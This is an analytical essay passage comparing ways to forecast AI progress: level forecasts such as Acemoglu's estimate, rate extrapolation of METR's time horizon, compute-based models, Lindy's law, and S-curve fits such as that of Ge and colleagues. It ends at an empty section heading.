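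The fifth competition had many more entrants. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on 5,507 teams that forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart. Only 48.4% of them beat the no-change forecast, and 35.8% beat a version that repeats the last seasonal cycle. The best benchmark was a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and 7.5% of teams beat it. If every team had chosen its best submission, 63.7% would have beaten the no-change forecast.

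The best teams did clearly beat exponential smoothing, with errors more than 20% smaller. But the top 50 teams' average improvement over it was 40% for Walmart's total sales and only about 3% for individual products. Trend and seasonal patterns outweigh randomness in the totals, while sales of one product in one shop are erratic and often have no trend.

Other kinds of simple benchmark are hard to beat too. In the sixth competition, which combined forecasting with investment, 38 of 163 teams forecast better than the benchmark, and only three did so in all 12 months, according to *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023).

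### When a trend is too weak to extend

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) found in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that the no-change forecast was very hard to beat on daily series, which are largely financial. On yearly series, nearly every method they plotted beat it.

Suppose a quantity changes in each period by a constant trend μ plus a random shock of typical size σ, and the shocks accumulate. A rate forecaster estimates the trend from the last n periods, with a typical error of σ/√n. Neither forecaster can foresee the shocks still to come, which add hσ² to the average squared error of any forecast h periods ahead. The two methods then add errors of their own:

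- The no-change forecast ignores the trend, which adds h²μ².
- The rate forecast gets the trend slightly wrong, which adds h²σ²/n.

The no-change forecast is therefore better whenever the trend is smaller than σ/√n, the typical error in estimating it. The distance h cancels out, so in this model, if a forecaster has too little data for extrapolation to beat the no-change forecast, forecasting further ahead doesn't help.

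Castle and colleagues found by simulation that average growth of 2.5% a year, with random variation of 10%, roughly reproduces the errors that the no-change forecast makes on yearly series. With those numbers, a forecaster needs 16 years of data before extending the trend becomes more accurate than assuming no change. This is one reason forecasters often damp a trend instead of extending it in full or ignoring it.

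AI capability is a very different kind of series. METR's time horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023, with an interval of 2.3 to 3.4, well above zero. The sales competitions therefore don't support a level forecast of the time horizon. They do support level forecasts of quantities where any effect of AI is still small compared with ordinary variation, such as next year's employment in a single occupation.

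### What people can observe and what they have to guess

Other forecasters start from present abilities because anyone can check what an AI system does today, while claims about its successors are guesses. People's guesses often make forecasts worse. In the same issue of Foresight, Paul Goodwin recalls a study he co-wrote of about 147,000 company demand forecasts. Staff often adjusted the computer's figures because of irrelevant information. This significantly reduced accuracy, especially when they raised the figures.

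Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from the GPT-4 period, argues that progress can mislead people in this way because they only discover the full size of some problems as they solve parts of them. Self-driving cars did well in a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. By 2023 they had driven millions of miles with nobody behind the wheel, but the post still judged them unready for general use. Engineers had to keep a car in its lane before they could learn about windblown rubbish, and they had to deal with rubbish before the cars could drive enough miles to encounter fire crews. Nobody the author knew of had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

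Chess gave a similar false signal. The only good players were people, so early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play well. Programs then learned to play well by searching through possible moves, which had little to do with general intelligence. Second Thoughts suggests that GPT-4's exam results may be misleading in the same way, because they might come from shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. If so, they would be weak evidence that GPT-4 could do the jobs for which those exams qualify people.

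This is a good argument against jumping from an impressive result to a much harder task, but later results have weakened it as an argument for a fixed list of abilities. The post described the tasks that language models had mastered as ones that need no context and take a qualified person a few minutes, without revision. It considered larger versions of the same models unlikely to move on to long, open-ended work, and human-level AI probably decades away. A 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks is hard to reconcile with the limit of a few minutes. The point about context has held up better, because METR's human times are for people who are new to the project.

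### How Acemoglu's calculation works

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7% extra output over ten years shows what a soft level forecast looks like in numbers. Erdil sets out its inputs:

| Input | Value | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that language models could take over, by share of US wages | 20% | The list of tasks stays as it looked in 2023 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | Automation costs stay near their level at the time |
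| Labour cost saved on an automated task | 30% | AI replaces a modest part of the work |
| Labour as a share of the task's total cost | 50% | Nothing |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI changes (0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%). Multiplying the last two gives the saving on each of those tasks (0.30 × 0.50 = 15%). The product of the two results is a total gain of 0.69%. Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% saving into a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Both work out to less than a tenth of a percent a year.

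The first input, from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), matters most for the choice of extrapolation because it fixes the range of tasks. The second, from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), is also questionable. It is the percentage of tasks they estimated were worth automating with computer vision, the technology for interpreting images, but the calculation applies it to language models.

If AI became so cheap that every task in the first row was worth automating, the gain would rise from 0.7% to 3%. If the list of tasks tripled to 60% of wages but still only 23% of them were worth automating, the gain would be 2.1%. With both changes, it would be 9%. A critic who expects a large effect therefore has to argue that the list should be longer, and also that the new tasks would be cheap to automate or that the savings on each task would be much larger.

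The same inputs can be used to estimate how much work AI could still take over if its progress stopped today. If AI systems stayed at their 2023 level, they could take over 4.6% of tasks, weighted by wages, at the costs of the time, and at most 20% if costs kept falling. Erdil and Acemoglu disagree less here than one might expect, because Erdil's objection is about the tasks AI cannot yet perform, which he expects to produce most of the economic gains.

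The answer also depends on the date of the freeze. Running the thought experiment with the systems of late 2026 would require a new list of tasks. So even a forecaster committed to holding the level fixed should not use a level from three years ago.

### Lists of abilities that went out of date

Erdil's case against starting from present abilities rests largely on history. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over different jobs. They assumed that a computer can only do a task if a programmer can write down what to do in every contingency, so they expected computers to do best on clearly specified problems where people can measure success. Over the next decade, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, produced systems that perform many tasks although nobody understands their internal calculations.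 Erdil grants that clear criteria for success still help, but now because they make it easier to improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts.

The next popular view among economists was that AI systems are "prediction machines". Most progress from 2012 to 2019 came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Economists concluded that AI would make prediction cheap. Erdil thinks they were wrong to expect future AI to look like better versions of these systems. Generative AI, which produces text and images, later changed what people used AI for.

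This second case seems less clear-cut than he suggests. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and in the book he quotes, the economists did expect cheap prediction to have surprising uses. They described the mechanism fairly well, but could infer very little from that description about which tasks the mechanism would eventually handle.

Erdil's clearest example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, listing what AI systems could and could not do. The table does not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were the abilities people noticed most by 2025. A forecaster who predicted only that each entry in the table would get cheaper and better would have missed all of them. Erdil expects the next ten years to bring changes just as large, and points to the sudden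 improvement in mathematics when language models began to use more computing power on each answer.

Erdil chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so the cases cannot show how often level forecasts fail. People who expected quick progress on self-driving cars were wrong. But Ng's table shows that a reasonable list of abilities, even one written by an expert, can become a poor guide within nine years.

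### Starting from the brain

Extending the rate doesn't solve this problem either, because a task that AI cannot do at all has no useful trend to extend. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks on which AI has reached some minimal competence. For the rest, he would start from how hard the task is and what resources a human brain uses to do it. The brain proves that a system with certain resources can do the task, and Erdil gives four that should be enough:

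- Running the system takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), a common estimate for the brain.
- Training takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, because a person lives for roughly a billion seconds by the age of 30, and 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴.
- The system needs as much training data as a person encounters while learning.
- The learning algorithm takes up much less than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to hold it, and finding it takes much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP. That ceiling comes from physical limits on how much useful computation evolution could have done.

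Erdil thinks AI developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data they need, but still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023.

To put a date on that, he treats the search for an algorithm as a matter of spending enough computing power. He puts the total spent by early 2025 at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten from there up to 10⁴⁵. If total spending grows by a factor G from its present value C, the chance of success along the way is

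P = log₁₀G / (45 − log₁₀C).

Erdil expects a thousandfold increase by 2030, or three powers of ten. That is 3 of the 15 powers of ten remaining (20%) if the starting point is 10³⁰, and 3 of 19 (16%) if it is 10²⁶. He halves the 20% in case the model is wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers, unlike evolution, can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

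Little of this depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, since neither 10¹⁵ nor 10²⁴ appears in the formula. They only support the claim that computing power is no longer the obstacle. In 1999, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ operations per second and Moore's law to predict human-level AI for 2029. His figure would raise the training requirement tenfold. Even a hundredfold error would mean a delay of only about four years, if training runs grew as fast as the spending in Erdil's calculation.

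The ceiling matters much more. Lowering it from 10⁴⁵ FLOP to 10⁴⁰ raises the 20% to 30%, and lowering it to 10³⁵ raises it to 60%. Erdil calls his assumption conservative because his ceiling is a physical limit and the real requirement may be far lower. But the even spread over powers of ten reflects ignorance rather than any measurement, and a different spread could give almost any answer.

The method also includes a rate forecast, because a thousandfold increase by 2030 requires spending on computing power to keep growing more than threefold a year, just as Kurzweil's date required Moore's law to continue. Erdil extrapolates what developers put into AI instead of what it can do. That may still be an improvement, because people can measure computing power even when every AI system scores zero on a task.

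Erdil's approach is more distinctive in predicting which tasks AI will master first. Eloundou and colleagues treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models. Erdil expects the reverse because, he argues, evolution gave people highly efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning, so AI has less of a disadvantage in science. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines. Forecasters who extrapolate from AI's current level couldn't reach that prediction, because they expect AI to spread from its present tasks to similar ones.

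### Capability can grow quickly while adoption grows slowly

A defender of the level forecast can accept all of this and still expect work and output to change little over the next few years. AI affects the economy only when people use it, and firms take time to adopt it. According to the US Census Bureau, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At METR's doubling time since 2023, the time horizon would grow 3.6-fold over the same eight months.

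Adoption is rising too, so the strict no-change forecast is wrong even here, but its error grows slowly. Someone who assumed in November that the share would stay at 18% would have been off by four percentage points in July. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, half of all firms will be using AI by early 2031.

The figure is an imperfect measure of economic effects because it counts a firm that uses AI for one small task the same as a firm that has handed most of its work to AI. Firms that already use AI could quickly come to rely on it much more while the share of firms using it rises slowly. AI could also become so much more useful that firms adopt it faster, which would make the slow rise of 2026 a poor guide to later adoption.

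Output rises in most years, so a forecast of no change usually assumes that the economy will keep growing at its normal rate. That assumption could be fairly accurate for two or three years even if AI capability grew enormously. But Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years, about as long as Ng's table took to go out of date. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect small effects early in that decade, but a much weaker reason to expect them near its end.

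## Why do others extend the recent rate of progress?

Slow adoption is weak evidence of what AI systems will be able to do. Many AI researchers think a forecast that AI ability will stay at its current level ignores the clearest fact in the record, that the systems have improved at a fairly regular pace for years. Julian Schrittwieser, who works at Anthropic and earlier worked on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, made this case in September 2025, amid widespread talk of an AI bubble. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that he compared the situation to early 2020, when politicians and journalists were slow to accept a pandemic that the trend in cases had already made obvious. He thinks people repeat that error when they see AI systems make mistakes today and conclude that AI will stay unreliable.

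In *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blogger recounts the philosopher William MacAskill's use of the same analogy. Early news reports said it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. But with cases doubling every 4.5 days, 300 would become about 30,000 within a month.

Samuel Hammond's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) divides commentators into those two camps, which roughly correspond to level and rate forecasters. He compares the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to the sea drawing back before a tsunami, when most people on the beach carry on as before. By 2026, he thinks, most have left the beach, but some still expect to ride out the wave in a high-rise. He blames "exponential blindness" and gives the example of the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data. The day their preprint came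 out, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that, he says, kept to the exponential trend. That is evidence against a plateau in early 2026, though it can't rule out a later one.

Hammond's labels are slightly unfair, because extrapolators rely on measurements too. But people who use the Covid analogy sometimes overstate what it proves. It shows that a low level today is weak evidence against a high level later, but only data about AI can show whether AI is on a curve like Covid's. Epidemiologists also understood how the virus spread far better than anyone understands AI progress.

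### How METR projected its trend to month-long tasks

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made the best-known forecast that extends the recent rate of AI progress. They asked when the 50% time horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often become useful after about that long. An AI system with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn the background to a job as a new employee does.

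The simplest version of their calculation starts from OpenAI's model o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A working month is 257 times as long, which is eight doublings. With a doubling time of 218 days, eight doublings take 4.8 years from o1's release. An error in the rate changes the forecast far more than an error in the level. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

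For their main estimate, the researchers fitted a line to the leading models from 2019 to 2025. To test how much the result depended on the data, they made 10,000 random changes for each source of error, such as the choice of tasks and models and the human completion times. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would have moved the estimate to around 2027, but they had little confidence in that trend because it rested on seven models. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a blogger extends a four-month doubling time, while admitting that this is irresponsible, and projects a month of software work by the end of 2027.

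The two-year range covers only noise in the data. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from whether the trend will change and whether METR's tasks represent real work. To examine the second question, they scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

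However, progress was no slower on messier tasks. Among tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. Within the range METR tested, messiness seems to lower the level of performance but not how fast it improves. It is unknown whether this holds for work as messy as a research paper.

Kwa and colleagues thought limits on computing power would slow the trend somewhat. They also thought AI systems would likely take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time left until horizons reached a month. That threshold is not far above the 12 hours METR later measured for Opus 4.6. So METR published a rate forecast without believing that the rate would necessarily stay constant.

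### Steady growth in computing power

A steady rate of progress is less surprising if the resources behind it also grow steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Kwa and colleagues report that it has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 in 2019, which is roughly 4.5-fold a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how growth in computing power (compute) could produce the trend in the time horizon. Their model has two parts:

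- The horizon h depends on effective compute, A × C. C is the compute used for training and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use it. If h is proportional to (A × C)^γ, then multiplying effective compute by a given factor always multiplies the horizon by the same factor.
- Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. A rises at a speed proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

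When E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the horizon then grows at the rate

γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

A constant g therefore gives a constant doubling time, and halving g makes the doubling time twice as long.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 17.5-fold. For the horizon to double every seven months at that pace, γ would have to be about 0.42, which means each doubling would need a little over five times as much effective compute. A straight line on METR's plot is therefore compatible with very steeply diminishing returns.

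The two trends alone are weak evidence for this model, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will fit a power law, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues also compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope for both families explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, but less so after the researchers corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

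A power law of this kind has a possible explanation in how language models make errors. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, build on the finding that a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of training compute: L = k × C^(−α). If a task requires T correct tokens (pieces of text) in a row and the errors are independent, the chance of success is about e^(−LT). Setting that to one half gives

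T = ln 2 / L = (ln 2 / k) × C^α.

The length of the longest task a model can complete in half its attempts is then also a power of compute. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces exponential growth in task length, even if the underlying technology does not accelerate.

This explains the shape of METR's trend better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues use a standard scaling law to calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If compute grows 17.5-fold a year, that increase would take about 19 months, whereas METR's long-run doubling time is seven months. One likely reason for the difference is that an error need not ruin a task if the model can correct it. In samples of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 had failed by repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Better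 recovery from mistakes could lengthen the horizon considerably even if the error rate per token hardly changed.

### The rate depends on continued spending

If growing compute sustains the trend, a forecast based on the recent rate assumes that companies will keep buying more compute. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. This delayed the forecast date for one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability, and by seven years at 80% reliability. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the period of slower growth.

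The size of the delay depends on the assumption that only compute, not the number or skill of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. If the model also includes researchers, their contribution can keep growing after compute growth slows, so the horizon's growth slows less. The main version also rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software quickly without more hardware. A forecaster who thinks that likely would reject the 2033 date. But the objection to simply extending METR's line is sound, because the past rate is the wrong one to use if spending slows and nothing replaces it.

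### How a series of S-curves can look like a straight line

Individual techniques usually stop delivering gains at some point. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which kept rising through three or four generations of engine, as each improved, reached its limits and gave way to a better one.

Suppose each new AI technique eventually multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Its contribution to the logarithm of the horizon is an S-curve, and the contributions add up. If a new technique arrives every τ years and adds D doublings, the horizon doubles D/τ times a year on average.

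How smooth the total looks depends on how much the S-curves overlap. If each technique takes as long to go from 10% to 90% of its full effect as the gap before the next one arrives, the combined rate stays within about 20% of its average. If each takes twice that long, the rate varies by less than 1%. Given the scatter in METR's measurements, either total would be hard to tell from a straight line, even though every S-curve in it flattens out.

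This argument is weakest in assuming that new techniques will keep arriving regularly. Kwa and colleagues suggest that one recent technique, training models to carry out long series of actions, may explain the faster progress since 2024. They could not tell whether its gains would continue or whether researchers had made the easiest ones first. Growing research budgets make regular discoveries more plausible, and companies have a strong reason to look for a successor when a technique stalls. But a succession of techniques can still end, as it did with airspeed. According to Alexander, the last generation of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next.

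### Alexander's argument from ignorance

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. But he argues that even somebody who understood nothing about AI should expect the trend to last for a while. He compares two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows only this should expect to wait much longer at the first.

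The rule behind this, called Lindy's law, is that a process of unknown cause will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted already. Suppose a trend has lasted T years and will last L years in total. If an observer comes across it at a random moment in its life, the fraction that is over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within d more years if L is at most T + d, which means the fraction is at least T/(T + d). The chance of that is

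P = 1 − T/(T + d).

Alexander dates the trend in AI to 2019, so T is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and there is an even chance that it lasts at least seven more years.

Alexander says the trend should last another seven years "on average", which is ambiguous. In this formula, seven years is the median, and the mean is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If seven years were the mean remaining time instead, a distribution of the same type (a Pareto distribution) would give the trend a 40% chance of ending within two years, since 1 − (7/9)² ≈ 0.40. Alexander also wonders what it means to assume a Pareto distribution for AI.

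The start date matters as much. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice, and he also mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017 (OpenAI released it in 2018). These are the results for four possible starting years:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years | Even chance that it has ended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, early in the deep learning boom | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 |
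| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, his usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024, when METR's trend became steeper | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

The last row seems the right one for anyone who extends the recent four-month doubling time. Alexander's own rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape, so the recent rate has a record of two years, and the seven-year record of the slower rate doesn't count towards it. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that AI will keep improving than to any particular fast rate. The percentages are not probabilities of a slowdown, because a change of shape could also be a speed-up.

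The assumption that people ask about a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. They tend to ask when it will end once it has become large and expensive, which may be late in its life. If so, the chance that it ends soon is higher than the formula gives.

Knowing about the inputs to AI progress can raise or lower the estimate. Companies plan and build data centres years ahead, so growth in compute is less likely to stop within two years than a trend we know nothing about. But the formula's 41% chance (7/17) that the trend lasts another ten years seems too high, because fivefold annual growth for that long would mean training runs using about ten million times today's compute. Anyone who doubts that such runs will be possible should choose a lower probability, unless they expect better algorithms or AI-run research to drive progress instead.

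Alexander demands that sceptics either offer a model of AI progress or accept Lindy's law as the default. That is reasonable, but rate forecasters have to accept the default too. Even with the 2019 start date, someone relying on Lindy's law alone should not think a rate forecast for the mid-2030s is more likely than not to hold.

### Hanson's estimate of a century or more

Extrapolating from the rate of progress can put human-level AI very far off if the rate comes from a poor measure, as in Robin Hanson's forecast of a century or more. In 2012 he estimated that, over the previous 20 years, AI in the areas he knew best had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. From 2012 to 2017 he informally asked roughly 15 experts for similar estimates of their own subfields. Melanie Mitchell, for instance, gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, according to AI Impacts'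 *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

At 5% per 20 years, the whole journey takes 400 years and 380 remain. At 10%, 180 remain.

The same arithmetic gives very different answers for different groups of experts. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied it to Hanson's answers and to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers:

| Whose estimates | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI |
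|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the subfield (69 people) | 24 |

Experienced researchers may have given slower rates because their averages included the slow decades, while most of the progress was recent. Two thirds of the people in the 2016 survey said progress in their subfield was speeding up. But newer researchers may also have overrated the advances they had worked on.

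A more basic problem is that nobody knew how far AI had to go in total. If the goal seems to move further away as AI advances, as Second Thoughts argues, an expert's estimate of the share of the distance covered can stay low through decades of real progress.

Hanson also assumed that the share would grow by equal additions. If it doubled every five years instead, it would go from 5% to 100% in about 22 years. The survey's estimates of progress can't show which assumption is right. METR's series is much better evidence for a rate, because researchers tested successive models on common tasks and found the same kind of growth over many doublings. Someone who extrapolates the rate can reasonably reject Hanson's estimate of a century and still extrapolate. Even so, his example is a reason not to convert a vague impression of progress into a date.

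### Which abilities arrive at which point on the line

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they object that nobody knows which abilities come with which point on the line. For example, perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, and its trend is easy to extend. But nobody could have worked out what perplexity a model would need to play chess at a given standard without building the model and testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can work out in advance the point at which AI becomes able to kill everyone, either.

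In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power to the level he thought matched a human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to the online wiki article *Moore's Law*, computing power reached his projected level in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. He had forecast the rate accurately but was wrong to assume that this level of computing power would bring human-level AI.

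The time horizon partly answers the objection, because its value is the length of a real task and people can look at examples. It is much less informative about tasks unlike METR's. In the forum discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, one contributor complains of a wide gap between METR's careful description of its graph and the popular reading of it as proof of exponential progress in general ability. A rate forecast of a one-month horizon applies to software tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. Concluding that AI could do a month of ordinary office work, or would have a dangerous ability, requires evidence beyond the trend line. Level and acceleration forecasts of the same measure have this problem too, so it is no reason to prefer either of them.

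People who know what a system can do may still value further improvements very differently. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so better models eventually make almost no difference to this engineer. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate, and keeps benefiting as long as models can handle longer tasks.

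## When does it make sense to expect the curve to flatten?

A success rate has to level off because it cannot exceed 100%. The time horizon has no maximum, so a forecaster who expects it to flatten needs another reason. Some look for a bend in the capability data. Others ask how long developers can keep increasing what they put into AI, such as money, chips, electricity and text. Both forecast deceleration, but the second kind of evidence is much better.

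### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Suppose E(t) is an exponential and K is a ceiling. The standard S-curve is then

h(t) = E(t) / (1 + E(t)/K).

While E is far below K, the denominator is close to 1 and h is nearly equal to the exponential. When E is far above K, h is nearly equal to K. The inflection point comes when E equals K, where h is half of K.

The table shows two S-curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten. Both are based on the same exponential, which starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

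| Months | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 39 | 60 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 84 | 339 |
| 48 | 4,096 hours | 98 | 804 |

After 16 months the two S-curves are still within 15% of each other, while METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two each way. The curves differ by a factor of two only after 28 months, and by then the lower one has passed its inflection point. A forecaster could detect the gap somewhat sooner by combining estimates for several models, but would still learn about the lower ceiling mostly by watching growth slow.

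Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doublings, or 13 months here, so small differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling a lot.

The formula does provide one check on a claim that the inflection point has passed. Percentage growth on an S-curve falls from the start and is half its initial rate at the inflection point, so the doubling time should be about twice as long as it was at first.

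### The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted

METR also fitted an S-curve in its original paper, and reported an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the 15 models in METR's data that were the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

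They accept that data alone cannot rule out either curve, so they also propose a mechanism. In their model, an AI system's horizon depends on two technologies. One is the base model, which developers improve with more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, in which developers train the model to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this in September 2024. The two multiply:

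horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each technology matters, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. When both technologies follow S-curves, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

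Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler version, the product of k identical S-curves whose inflection points are spaced evenly, α apart. Before the first inflection point every curve is growing exponentially, so the product grows k times as fast as one curve alone. Between the first inflection point and the last, it follows, up to a constant factor,

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).

After the last one, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

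They describe this as exponential progress until the final inflection point. Their formula fits that description less well, because growth slows each time a curve levels off. With three curves, the speed drops from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. METR's doubling times got shorter, which means growth sped up. Their fitted model avoids this problem because reasoning arrives late and adds speed, whereas in the theorem every curve grows from the beginning.

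Multiplying technologies is the same as adding their logarithms, so this is the earlier argument about a series of S-curves. It again depends on whether another technique as useful as reasoning will arrive. Ge and colleagues say only knowledge of the field can answer this, and they leave the question open.

### Measuring the errors in minutes

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated the average squared difference between each curve and METR's horizons. They give no units, but errors of this size only make sense in minutes. The last column shows the square root of this average.

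| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Mean squared error in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 20% miss on GPT-5's 137-minute horizon adds about 750 to the total before averaging. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so a curve that put it ten times too low would add only 13. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a tenfold miss counts the same for any model, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also uses the logarithm. A curve fitted that way is bound to look worse when scored in minutes.

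The table also seems to rank fitting methods as much as curve shapes. Setting γ₂ to zero turns the product of two exponentials into a single exponential like METR's, so the product's best fit should score at least as well as METR's curve, yet its error is more than eight times larger. For the same reason, the product of two S-curves should not do worse than a single S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted the combined models to the chance of success on each task but fitted the single S-curve directly to the horizons, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

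They also acknowledge that they judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the technologies multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and keeps the claim that the inflection point has passed.

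The paper does not state the ceiling, but we can estimate it because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and METR gave them horizons of 92 and 137 minutes. The curve must therefore level off between three and four hours.

In a rough reconstruction, such a curve fits the older models badly. It has to start with a doubling time of about three months to reach that midpoint in June 2025 and also pass near o1's 39 minutes six months earlier. Extending it back to March 2023 gives GPT-4 a horizon of 20 seconds or less.

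### What happened next

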